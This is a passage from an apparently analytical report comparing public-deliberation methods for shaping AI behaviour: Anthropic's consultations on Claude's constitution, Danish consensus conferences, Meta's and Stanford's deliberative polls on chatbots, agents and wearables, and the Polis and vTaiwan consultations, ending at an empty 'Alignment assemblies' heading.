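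According to the same reports, Anthropic also hoped to persuade participants to take seriously the idea that AI systems might be conscious. If so, the company was acting as an advocate to its own advisers. Navon says that Anthropic's representatives implied a very high probability that Claude is conscious, but Charles Camosy, a professor of medical humanities at Creighton University, says that nobody pushed participants towards a view of Claude's moral status.

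The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh told the newspaper that religious language can also serve a company's business. He still sees an advantage in companies stating which traditions they draw on, because critics then have something to contest. But he thinks the choice can't remain with a few companies, and he warns that American firms risk exporting American values along with their models.

Askell told W Magazine that she hopes to expand the present range of advisers as far as possible, first to the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then to other countries. She said that Claude tends to tiptoe around religion when it discusses grief, though many religious people would find it helpful to have their tradition acknowledged. She is sure that Anthropic is missing other things too. Her plan would consult more groups, but starting with the United States does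 little to ease Coeckelbergh's worry about American values.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the AI commentator Zvi would like Anthropic to promise always to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the constitution, and to announce publicly whenever it overrides either of them. This would protect the document against quiet changes by the company's leadership, but would give no one outside the company a say.

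Carlsmith said at Yale that decisions about Anthropic's constitution are "pretty informal", with an organisation chart and "final deciders", and that very few people write such documents. Anthropic had earlier asked members of the public for principles in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, but Carlsmith would look for democratic authority in the ordinary, messy business of electing governments and passing laws. He considers that a much better expression of what the public wants than a focus group or a set of consulted experts. He adds that even American democracy would not be enough, because the people whose lives are at stake live all over the world.

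## Danish consensus conferences

At a Danish consensus conference, experts advise about 14 ordinary people, who question them in public and then write the report themselves. The outside reviewers of Claude's constitution, by contrast, advised the staff who wrote it. The Danish Board of Technology, a state-funded body that assessed new technologies and encouraged public debate about them, held the first consensus conference in 1987 and another 21 by 2002.

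### From medical panels to lay panels

The Board adapted the format from the "consensus development conference", which began in the United States in 1977 as a way for experts to assess medical technologies (Hendriks, 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*). Danish medical researchers borrowed it in 1983.

In the medical version, according to Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*, a planning committee wrote the main questions, then picked a group of experts and a separate panel to question them. The panel consisted of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patients' representatives. It heard roughly 15 papers on the first day, questioned the experts on the second morning and wrote a joint statement that night. The first conference was on early detection of breast cancer. The experts favoured general screening by mammography, but the panel found no evidence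 that it worked and declined to recommend it.

In the medical conferences, the panel wrote the consensus statement, so it could overrule the experts. The Danish Board of Technology kept that rule but filled the panel with members of the public. It also added two preparatory weekends and let the panel write the questions, which the planners of the medical conferences had written themselves.

### Who controls each step

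The Board varied the details from one conference to the next, but the usual sequence was as follows:

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The Board's governors choose from public suggestions | The Board |
| Planning | Six to eight professionals oversee the balance of the project | The Board, which assembles this committee |
| Invitations | About 2,000 randomly chosen people receive a letter | The Board |
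| Panel | Those interested write about themselves and their motives, and 12 to 16 get a place | The Board |
| Briefing | A writer, often a science journalist, prepares the material | The planning committee, which approves it |
| Questions | The panel meets for two weekends and decides what to ask | The panel, with a facilitator |
| List of possible witnesses | Someone draws up a list of suitable experts | The planning committee and the Board's staff |
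| Choice of witnesses | The panel picks from the list | The panel, usually with help from staff |
| Public hearings | Experts answer the panel's questions, and the audience may ask its own | The panel, with a moderator |
| Report | The panel drafts its conclusions, often late into the night | The panel |
| Corrections | Experts point out factual errors | The panel, which keeps its opinions |

Accounts of the invitations differ. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, puts the number at 2,000. The Board's own description, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, gives 1,000 as an example. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the format, wrote in a 1995 essay for the Context Institute that the Board advertised for volunteers in newspapers. The Board may have changed its method over the years.

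The panel has limited freedom in choosing its expert witnesses. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, reports that members pick from the planning committee's suggestions. Hendriks says that organisers compile the list with a steering committee and usually help with the choice because panel members find it difficult. The Board claimed only that citizens "participate in choosing the experts". In Sclove's account, the panel has even less control, because the Board assembles the experts itself after seeing the panel's questions. Panel members are unlikely to call a critic they have never heard of unless somebody puts her on the list.

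The panel in a consensus conference has more control over the questions than a focus group does. Hamlett points out in *Consensus Conferences* that panel members can raise their own issues, whereas a company that runs a focus group asks people to react to issues it has chosen.

But the panel's questions have to fit a topic other people have chosen. Heierbacher writes in *The Danish Board of Technology* that the Board received 172 suggestions for 2002 and selected six. Eleven governors made the selection. The research minister appointed four of them directly and the other seven on the recommendation of bodies such as trade unions, employers, local authorities and research councils.

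### What four panels concluded

The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme. In November 1992 another panel considered genetically modified animals. Sclove reports that its members thought it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for cancer.

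Klüver (1998) claims in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* that the 1992 panel did "as fine a job as an ethicist could" and had a political credibility that no single academic can have. Klüver worked for the Board, so he was praising his own organisation's method.

The September 1995 conference on gene therapy shows how much a panel depends on the way experts answer its questions. The experts told the panel that patents cannot cover medical treatments, and cited Danish practice. But patent law differs between countries, and a country that refuses to patent a method of treatment may still grant patents on the products doctors use to carry it out. A panel worried about who would own gene therapy could have been more reassured by this answer than it should have been.

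Fourteen citizens considered genetically modified food on 12–15 March 1999. According to Participedia, they wanted very strict regulation rather than a complete ban. They saw few direct advantages in such food at the time but thought some might emerge. They asked for checks on health and the environment, full information for consumers, measures against monopolies, and good access to modified plants for developing countries. They also wanted more public money for research, so that the authorities approving products would know as much as the manufacturers.

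That last request goes beyond choosing aims. It would let the regulators' own experts challenge the manufacturers' experts, which is the kind of competition Christiano relies on.

### Economists before a lay panel

Most of the Board's conferences examined a technology, but the one Blok studied, in May 2003, examined the expertise of environmental economists. They estimate the monetary value of environmental benefits and damage so that governments can compare them with the cost of a policy. Denmark's right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money", and in 2002 it had created an institute that relied largely on such calculations, with the controversial statistician Bjørn Lomborg as its director. Some environmental scientists and left-of-centre politicians suspected that the institute was there to justify spending cuts.

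Blok attended the conference, analysed its documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator. He could not observe the panel's private discussions, so he inferred from what its members wrote which experts had persuaded them.

Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist, and representatives of Denmark's Ethical Council and a nature conservation group. The Board wanted to avoid a quarrel over environmental economics, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses. The briefing material assumed that the method would become more influential. Blok thinks this is an important reason the panel answered "yes, but". Members were free to reject the method altogether, but doing so would have looked naive.

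The economists ran into trouble over the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit or harm counts than a present one. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, damage worth 100 million kroner in 50 years counts as about 23 million today, while at a rate of zero it counts in full. The sociologist, who had experience with the surveys economists use to put a price on nature, proposed a rate of zero, knowing that this would wreck the method. The economists' replies showed how far apart their own views on the rate were, and the panel noted in its report that they "seem to disagree amongst themselves".

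Economists had mostly treated uncertainty as a lack of data, and several blamed the gaps on natural science. A natural scientist challenged this view of uncertainty. He spoke about dangers that nobody yet knows to look for and about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before they have full proof. The panel featured that principle prominently in its report.

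The panel accepted environmental economics as "a useful practical tool" under certain conditions. Economists should state major uncertainties openly, and experts from fields such as sociology, psychology and medicine should help design and check their studies. Politicians should set the goals of environmental policy, and economists should not settle the ethical questions alone. The panel also objected that surveys asking people what they would pay for nature treat them too much as consumers and too little as citizens.

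Lay questioning gave the economists' critics an opening, but in Blok's account two expert witnesses, the sociologist and the natural scientist, did the most to weaken the economists' case. Both understood the technical details and were willing to discuss the values behind them. The representatives of the Ethical Council and the conservation group had less effect because their concerns were easy to dismiss as vague, though Blok acknowledges that this is his own judgement. Some of the sociologist's points reappeared almost word for word in the panel's report, which Blok takes as a sign of her credibility. The same thing could be expected if the panel had stopped deferring to the economists and started deferring to her.

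In other respects the experts kept their authority. The panel put scientific questions in one block and "ethics and culture" in another, so economists mostly answered the first and other witnesses the second. This preserved the idea that economists supply facts and politicians add values afterwards. Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as 'extended peer groups'*, had presented lay panels as a way for citizens to join scientists in criticising scientific advice. The 2003 panel did that for four days, but it proposed only other scientists as permanent checks on economists.

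It also asked for an agreed discount rate, because members feared that people who produced studies for the government could manipulate the results by varying the rate. A fixed rate would make that harder, but the choice of rate partly reflects how much people today owe to later generations, which is a question about aims. If economists settled the rate among themselves, the public would lose its say on one of the most important value judgements in the calculation.

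The coordinator told Blok that panel members "lost some respect" for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens "would not listen". Blok concludes that such events are valuable partly as "expert dissent conferences", which expose disagreements among specialists.

### Britain and the United States

By 2004 organisers had held at least 50 consensus conferences in 16 countries, according to Hendriks. In Denmark the Board had close links with Parliament, but elsewhere the organisers were often museums, universities or foundations without such links.

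Britain held a national conference on plant biotechnology in 1994. Blok's analysis draws on two critiques of it, both published in 1996. Barns questioned the separation of technical issues from ethical and political ones. Blok then found the same separation in Denmark. Purdue pointed to tensions between academic experts, who were supposed to be independent, and experts from government and industry. He also thought such a conference could become an elaborate science lesson for people whom the organisers had defined as ignorant.

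The first American conference, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, took place in April 1997, and David Guston published an evaluation of its impact two years later. Hamlett counts about 15 conferences in the United States, all of them part of research on public deliberation. North Carolina State University held ten, including six over the internet on global warming.

Hendriks reviewed evaluations of consensus conferences and of planning cells, a similar German format. Participants took the work seriously, learned about the subject and often changed their preferences. Most found the experience fulfilling. Politicians and other influential people sometimes changed their view of what ordinary citizens could do, but rarely their view of the policy. In several cases journalists wrote more about the novelty of the event than about its subject. These findings are good evidence that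 lay people can do the work, but they don't show that the panels' conclusions were sound.

### Who comes, how many, and whether they agree

Inviting people at random doesn't produce a random panel, because few of them apply. According to Participedia, the Board drew its final members from 120 to 150 applicants, or 6 to 7.5 per cent of the 2,000 people invited. These applicants were willing to write a letter about their motives and give up about eight days over three months. The Board could balance the panel by age, sex, education, occupation and region, but it had no way to include people who never reply to official letters. Hendriks notes that organisers can reduce this problem by paying participants and following up with people who hesitate.

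Even a random panel of 14 would miss many kinds of experience. If one person in ten has been through a suicidal crisis, there is a 23 per cent chance that none of the 14 has. Hendriks says that organisers aim for diversity and don't claim that the panel is a statistical sample. Sclove concedes that 15 people would be a feeble sample of the United States, but argues that hearing from them is better than hearing from no ordinary citizens. This defence is reasonable for a panel that only gives advice, but would be poor for one whose conclusions went straight into a model specification.

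Planning cells include more people than a Danish panel, but their members have much less control. Organisers run many cells of about 25 members each. A Bavarian project on consumer protection in 2001 and 2002 had 18 cells and 425 participants. The organisers and the body that pays them choose the topics and witnesses in advance so that every cell follows the same programme. The organisers also combine the results into a single report, though a group of participants approves the drafts.

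Another risk is that members will give in to reach agreement. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) describes consensus as emerging from deliberation, not from a majority vote or negotiation. Blok, however, thinks the statement he studied was most probably a product of negotiation and compromise. Compromise is likely because the panel has to finish its text in time to present it to the press. According to Hendriks, Danish organisers encouraged members to see how close they could come to agreement but did not force them to agree. Organisers in other countries let panels publish majority and minority statements.

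A German conference on genetic diagnostics in 2001 shows why that option matters. All 11 women on the panel opposed genetic testing of embryos before implantation, while all but one of the men supported it. Expert committees and public debate had not revealed this difference, and a text that everyone could sign would probably have hidden it.

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called *group polarisation*. Hamlett replies that most studies of such problems looked at groups without a facilitator, and that a well-trained one can restrain dominant members and bring in neglected arguments. This would make a good facilitator, whom the organisers hire, one of the most influential people in the room.

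### What became of the Board

The Danish government dissolved the Board as a public body in 2011. EPTA's *Denmark*, a page by the European network of technology assessment bodies, records that the organisation continued as a private foundation after the law establishing it ended in 2012. It merged with another participation organisation, DeltagerDanmark, in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. The foundation still runs public consultations but no longer has the old Board's legal tie to Parliament.

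None of the 22 conferences up to 2002 was about AI, although one in 2000 dealt with electronic surveillance. More recent Nordic projects on AI have used other formats. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) reports on a discussion among 26 citizens about AI in public services. The Board gives mental health support as one example of where AI may play a significant role.

Democracy X is running "citizen labs" from February to December 2026 on an AI assistant for Danish public services. According to EPTA's *Citizen labs*, the aim is to learn what people hope and fear from the assistant and which values should guide its development. Democracy X does not describe the labs as a consensus conference.

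## Deliberative polls with expert briefings

In a *deliberative poll*, organisers write the questions and the possible answers, whereas members of a Danish consensus conference wrote their own questions and report. Poll participants rate the answers twice, before and after learning about the subject. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the method and directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, wants to know what a population would think if it knew more about an issue and had talked it over. Other researchers try to estimate this statistically, without bringing anyone together.

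### How a poll runs

1. A polling firm puts a questionnaire to a sample meant to represent the population.
2. Organisers invite some of these people to an event, usually lasting a weekend. Others form a control group, which only answers questionnaires.
3. Participants receive briefing materials that give arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee, ideally one with opposing views, checks the materials first.
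4. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. Experts with competing views answer those questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants and the control group answer the questionnaire again.

Each participant fills in their own form, and nobody asks the group to reach a consensus, so a dissenter doesn't have to win the others over or give in to them. A split like the one between men and women on the German genetics panel would show up in the results without a minority report.

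The event's estimated effect is the change in participants' ratings minus the change in the control group's. If participants' support for a proposal rises by 1 point on a ten-point scale and the control group's rises by 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.6 points.

This design involves more people than a consensus conference. A true random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 26 for a panel of 14. But participants have less freedom, because they can't add to the list of proposals. If someone in a poll about the hopeless user suggested asking the user's permission before a reviewer reads anything, her group might like the idea, but nobody could rate it unless the organisers had already included it.

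### Meta's poll on chatbots

In October 2023 Meta held a deliberative poll with Fishkin's lab on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. Meta chose the countries, and each held separate discussions. Software moderated the small video groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet members and intervening when someone was uncivil. Participants rated most of the 38 proposals on the agenda from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

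Participants most clearly wanted users to know what a chatbot is doing. After the discussions, 25 to 38 per cent of participants, depending on the country, favoured letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, compared with 78 to 88 per cent if the user knew and could delete the history. More than 70 per cent in every country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance. The largest swing in support came in Spain, where the share who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38 to 54 per cent.

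Swings like that can mislead without a control group. Among Americans, support for keeping an "entertaining" chatbot to its own subject rose from 43 to 58 per cent. But their average rating rose by only 0.28 points more than the control group's, which is not statistically significant. Many people had also simply stopped answering "don't know". After subtracting the control group's changes, Chang and colleagues found these effects:

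| Country | Significant changes | Largest change | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 | −1.15 | Use past conversations without telling the user |
| Germany | 8 | +1.01 | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations |
| Spain | 11 | +0.99 | Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them |
| United States | 4 | −0.60 | Use past conversations without telling the user |

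With about 36 proposals compared in each country, chance alone would produce roughly two significant results per country, so the American total is not impressive. The German figure also needs caution, because German participants began 0.7 points below their control group on that proposal, and groups that start apart often converge regardless of what happens in between.

Chang and colleagues overstate how well the results generalise to each country's population. The polling firm, YouGov, recruits from people who have signed up to take surveys, and only 9.4 per cent of those it interviewed took part. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. YouGov weighted the answers by traits such as age, gender and education, but this does not correct for any unusual interest in AI among participants.

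One proposal was close to the case of the hopeless user. It would let chatbots detect how a person feels and steer the conversation accordingly to give as much support as possible, provided the person knows about it. Between 61 and 76 per cent supported it after discussion. Compared with the control groups, ratings rose by about 0.6 points in Germany and Spain, with no significant change in Brazil or the United States. But the wording mentions a benefit and no drawback, so a developer can't learn from the answers how many needless intrusions people would accept to reach one more person in danger.

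Separate ratings also leave trade-offs unsettled. In all four countries, majorities wanted chatbots to prioritise standard answers that don't rely on user data, but majorities also supported using people's online activity, with permission, to personalise answers. Chang and colleagues reasonably infer that participants wanted personalisation to be something users switch on. That would reconcile the two results, but participants did not vote on it.

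### Later polls on agents and glasses

Meta's next poll with Stanford, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), participants considered how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. They came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. There were 887 of them, according to an unofficial copy of Meta's *Community Forums* page.

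In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in an industry-wide forum on AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of them in complex medical and financial matters. They were more open to letting agents act alone if a user had to give final approval. In both countries they preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, as long as the agent asks the user instead of guessing from location or language. Stanford has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

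Meta also held its own forum that November on AI wearables, chiefly glasses that can record what the wearer sees. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) gives a total of 550 participants, about 250 of them in India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports in detail on 319 Americans:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer controls when the AI processes the surroundings and captures content | 72.5% | 85.5% |
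| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| Companies decide how people use the glasses in public | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| No rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |

These are simple before-and-after figures. Among these proposals, the average rating shifted most, by 1.3 points, towards letting workplaces and schools decide. Opposition to glasses that automatically decide what to capture rose from 55 to 73 per cent, mostly because previously undecided people made up their minds.

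### What the companies undertook to do

The companies offered to publish and consider the answers. In April 2024, Meta released the chatbot results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) and promised a similar forum in more countries, which it then held. Meta says that its teams use the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", and it has promised periodic updates on how each forum affects its decisions. These commitments do not oblige Meta to follow a result, even one with 88 per cent support.

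In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the 2025 discussions "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Companies can most easily accept findings that confirm what they were already doing. A better test of whether they accept the public's conclusions would be a case in which participants rejected something a company wanted to sell.

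Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", though Meta was still working out how best to bring public input into its systems. By June 2026 he had left the company. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) still praises Meta's programme and favours having the public define values and experts handle implementation. But he writes that many early efforts to gather public input on AI were treated as "nice to have" and easily kept apart from the real decisions.

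### Reading or talking

In all ten national samples for which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives figures, from 2023 to 2025, participants thought better of AI's effect on their lives after the event than before it. The gains ranged from 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. Accurate information may have eased unfounded fears, or the materials for these events, which AI companies had sponsored, may have leaned slightly in AI's favour. Knowing which part of a deliberative poll changes minds would help in judging between these explanations. If it is mostly the reading, the people who write the briefing matter most.

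A European poll from 2009 offers a clue. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, studied 348 people from across the European Union who spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. They had received briefing materials beforehand, and they answered the same questions at four points:

| Measure, from 0 to 10 | Recruitment | Arrival | End of event | August |
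|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting climate action ahead of economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 |
| Importance of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 |
| Importance of immigration | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 |
| Favourable view of immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 |

On every measure, between 53 and 63 per cent of the change in participants by the end of the event happened before they arrived. The briefing may have caused this early change, but so may the European election campaign then under way, or participants' knowledge that they would soon be discussing the subjects with strangers. The control group answered only at recruitment and in August, so there is no way to tell how much of the early change the campaign caused.

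Sanders doesn't attribute participants' changes of opinion to the briefing. He tested five explanations, and none accounted for the changes: the kind of people who attend, gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion, pressure to conform, and the influence of the briefing, experts, politicians and other participants. People who found the briefing more useful for clarifying their thoughts didn't change their minds more than others did. Only four of the 72 effects he estimated were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those was in the opposite direction from what he had predicted. This is weak evidence that briefings don't matter, because people's ratings of how useful a document felt are a poor measure of how much it changed their minds.

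Sanders notes that several earlier studies, including one by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) on deliberative polling in Britain, found that gains in knowledge explained an important part of the change in opinion. He measured each person's gain directly, while the earlier studies inferred it, which may explain why his results differ. Even if the earlier studies are right, they don't show whether reading or talking changed people's opinions, because participants can learn a fact from the briefing, an expert or another participant.

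Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, used an experiment to separate the effects of the stages. Their poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, covered airport expansion and revenue sharing between towns. They randomly assigned half the participants to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss revenue sharing first. Halfway through, everyone had received the same preparation, but each half had discussed only one issue. Any difference between the halves on an issue could therefore be attributed to the discussions and expert sessions.

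Those sessions accounted for much of the change on one issue but not on the other. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* explains that discussion had a smaller effect on views about the airport, probably because local people had already heard about it and argued over it. The experiment was small, with 133 participants. Still, if discussion matters most on unfamiliar subjects, it should matter a good deal for questions few people have debated, such as when a chatbot may override a user's wishes.

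In 2003, the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reached a different conclusion after studying a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest. The jurors changed their minds more while taking in information and thinking it over than during the formal discussion that followed. That early stage included a site visit and expert witnesses as well as background reading, so the finding suggests that whoever supplies the information has influence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the written briefing. It also rests on a single small jury.

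Discussion isn't necessarily a healthier influence than expert briefings. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) ran discussions in Geneva about foreigners' political rights under three sets of rules. Opinions changed most when participants didn't have to take a position at the outset, but people in those groups learned nothing measurable, the quality of discussion was poor and group influence was strongest. A large shift of opinion in a deliberative poll therefore doesn't by itself show that people have thought well.

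Together these studies make it likely that information given before or outside the group discussions causes a substantial part of the change, but not that it always causes most of it. A substantial part is enough to give whoever writes the briefing real power over the result.

### Fishkin's answer, and its limits

Fishkin's method is designed to address this worry. Outsiders check the briefing for balance and accuracy before participants see it, each proposal comes with arguments on both sides, and experts who disagree with each other answer participants' questions. For the industry-wide forum, the outside reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. Outside review is much better than letting a company's staff write the material alone, because a critic who sees a draft can point out a false claim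 or a missing objection.

The two checks are not fully independent. In Meta's 2023 poll, the advisory committee vetted the briefing and also provided many of the experts, so if its members had all overlooked an argument, the experts might well have overlooked it too. The views that held steady had survived only the counterarguments that the committee, the experts and the other participants thought of, although Chang and colleagues write that these views had survived "all the counter arguments". In the 2025 wearables forum, participants could also put questions to a chatbot, and 56.5 per cent of the Americans did. It answered only from the briefing materials, so it could not add anything the briefing had left out.

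Vetting for balance also has little effect on which proposals people get to rate. In the wearables forum, all three proposals about what the glasses should capture were written from the wearer's point of view ("without my involvement", "ask me for permission first", "I should control"). In discussion, participants worried about passers-by who might not want to be recorded. But none of the proposals would have given passers-by a say, so the 85.5 per cent support for the wearer's control doesn't show whether participants would have put the wearer's wishes ahead of those of passers-by.

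## Polis, vTaiwan and alignment assemblies

Polis is an open-source tool for online consultations that dates from 2012. Its users can add their own proposals for others to vote on, unlike participants in a deliberative poll. The makers of Polis want to shift *agenda-setting*, the power to decide which questions and options people consider, from organisers to participants.

### How Polis works

Organisers write a short prompt and usually some *seed statements*, which they add before participants contribute their own. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that leaving out replies makes it harder for one person to drag a conversation off topic.

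The software groups people who vote alike. It records each participant's votes as a row of numbers (+1 for agree, −1 for disagree, 0 for pass) and fills the gaps with the average vote on each statement. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces each row to a point on a flat map, where people with similar votes are close together. The software then divides the points into two to five opinion groups, preferring the number that separates them most cleanly. It doesn't use the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

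Polis then searches for common ground with a score called *group-informed consensus*. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(agree votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Passes count towards the total number of votes. The added 1 and 2 set each estimate at one half before anyone has voted and stop the first few votes from counting too heavily. The resulting score ranks statements by their support across differing groups, known as *bridging agreement*, rather than by their total support.

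Suppose that there are two groups, one of 300 people and one of 100, and that everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Support in group of 300 | Support in group of 100 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 65% | 0.16 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

A's score is 241/302 × 21/102, or about 0.16, and B's is 181/302 × 61/102, or about 0.36. A simple count favours A, but B's score is more than twice as high because the smaller group counts as much as the larger one.

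This protects minorities, but only those the software identifies as groups. Suppose the software had split the 300 people into two groups of 150, with 100 per cent support for B in one and 20 per cent in the other. B's score would fall from 0.36 to 0.12. A third statement with 54 per cent support in every group would then beat B with a score of 0.16, whereas with the original two groups it would have scored 0.29 and lost.

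In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. He recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 of them, and in 42 of those he got a different number of groups than Polis had reported. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting from its previous groups each time, so the result depends partly on those earlier groupings. Its calculation also never chooses fewer than two groups, even when the public broadly agrees.

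### Taiwan asks about Uber

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a public consultation process that grew out of the mass protests of Taiwan's Sunflower Movement in 2014. According to Participedia, government minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon that December held by g0v ("gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers and activists. She asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy.

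In a vTaiwan consultation, volunteers and officials first define an issue and explain it to the public. People then vote using Polis. Officials, companies, specialists and other interested parties discuss the results at a public meeting, and the government decides what to turn into law.

In 2015 vTaiwan took up UberX, which let private drivers carry paying passengers. The Polis prompt, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), asked whether UberX should obey the same laws as taxis and car rental firms. It linked to a reading list and told people to begin their statements with "I feel". But it described online ride-hailing as innovative and UberX as offering different choices and experiences, which taxi drivers might not have considered neutral.

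Organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider mix of people. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped people who voted fewer than seven times, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, instead reports more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements.

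Participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. They disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners and whether Uber already had enough regulation. But both groups thought taxi services could improve and wanted fair rules, safe rides and liability insurance. A fixed questionnaire might have asked only about the points of conflict. Wording also affected the results, since some subjects divided people in one phrasing and united them in another.

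In the Uber case, the specialists responded after the public had voted, unlike at a Danish consensus conference. The transcript of the meeting on 27 August 2015 (archive.tw, 2015) lists officials responsible for transport, tax and commerce, and three transport academics. A large taxi company, a taxi trade association and Uber also sent representatives. A legal research institute had analysed the Polis results and compared them with foreign rules. The organisers presented six joint recommendations from the public and admitted that some contradicted one another.

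The transport ministry and Uber then interpreted the results in their own favour. The ministry's representative argued that Uber set prices, trained drivers and assigned rides, so it was running a taxi business, not arranging shared journeys. He added that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis and their drivers earned little. Uber's representative picked out statements on which both groups agreed, including that the sharing economy creates jobs, and said both groups wanted new rules for new services. Polis had identified general points of agreement, but the companies and officials could still argue about what followed from them.

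### What became law

Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who helped run the consultation and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said in an interview on archive.tw that the consensus was for Uber to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide insurance. At the time of the interview, UberX had not yet met these conditions.

The government loosened some taxi rules. Taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end services could operate through apps as long as they didn't undercut existing taxis, according to the online magazine Shareable. That condition seems at odds with the public's joint recommendation that regulation should not protect vested interests. Fines for Uber drivers continued.

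*Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) reports that Taiwan then suspended Uber from February to April 2017 and fined it more than $10 million. Afterwards, each driver had to work through a licensed car rental agency, pass a background check, hold a professional licence and buy commercial insurance that covered passengers. The researchers interviewed 19 drivers, who generally viewed these requirements more positively than negatively because the rules made the work feel legitimate and secure.

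In April 2019 Uber's Amit Jain met Tang to discuss another draft rule that would separate car rental from taxi services (archive.tw (2019)). In a later conversation on archive.tw, Tang described Uber as a legal taxi company under Taiwan's law on multi-purpose taxis.

The insurance requirement matches what both opinion groups had wanted, but this is only weak evidence that the consultation caused it. Chen and colleagues note that London also required insurance when it allowed Uber to return. The final arrangement, with Uber operating as a taxi company, is also close to what the transport ministry had argued for in 2015.

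### Why vTaiwan faded

By one widely repeated count, vTaiwan let more than 200,000 people help shape 26 pieces of national legislation. But Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that it had not decided anything major since 2018. Hsu said legislators didn't take its recommendations seriously because the government had no duty to adopt them. *vTaiwan*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says that staff from the responsible agencies had to take part, which is a much weaker obligation than having to act on the recommendations.

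A draft passage from the book *Plurality* listed the effort involved and the narrow range of topics among the reasons for vTaiwan's decline. In March 2024 a member of vTaiwan's chat channel, archived by g0v, shared the passage and asked whether the group should help revise it. Tang says on archive.tw that vTaiwan also declined because most of the volunteers moved to pandemic work in 2020. Official consultations now start on Join, a government platform where people can petition for a policy. vTaiwan resumed after the pandemic, with more experimental work on how to govern AI.

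### Alignment assemblies

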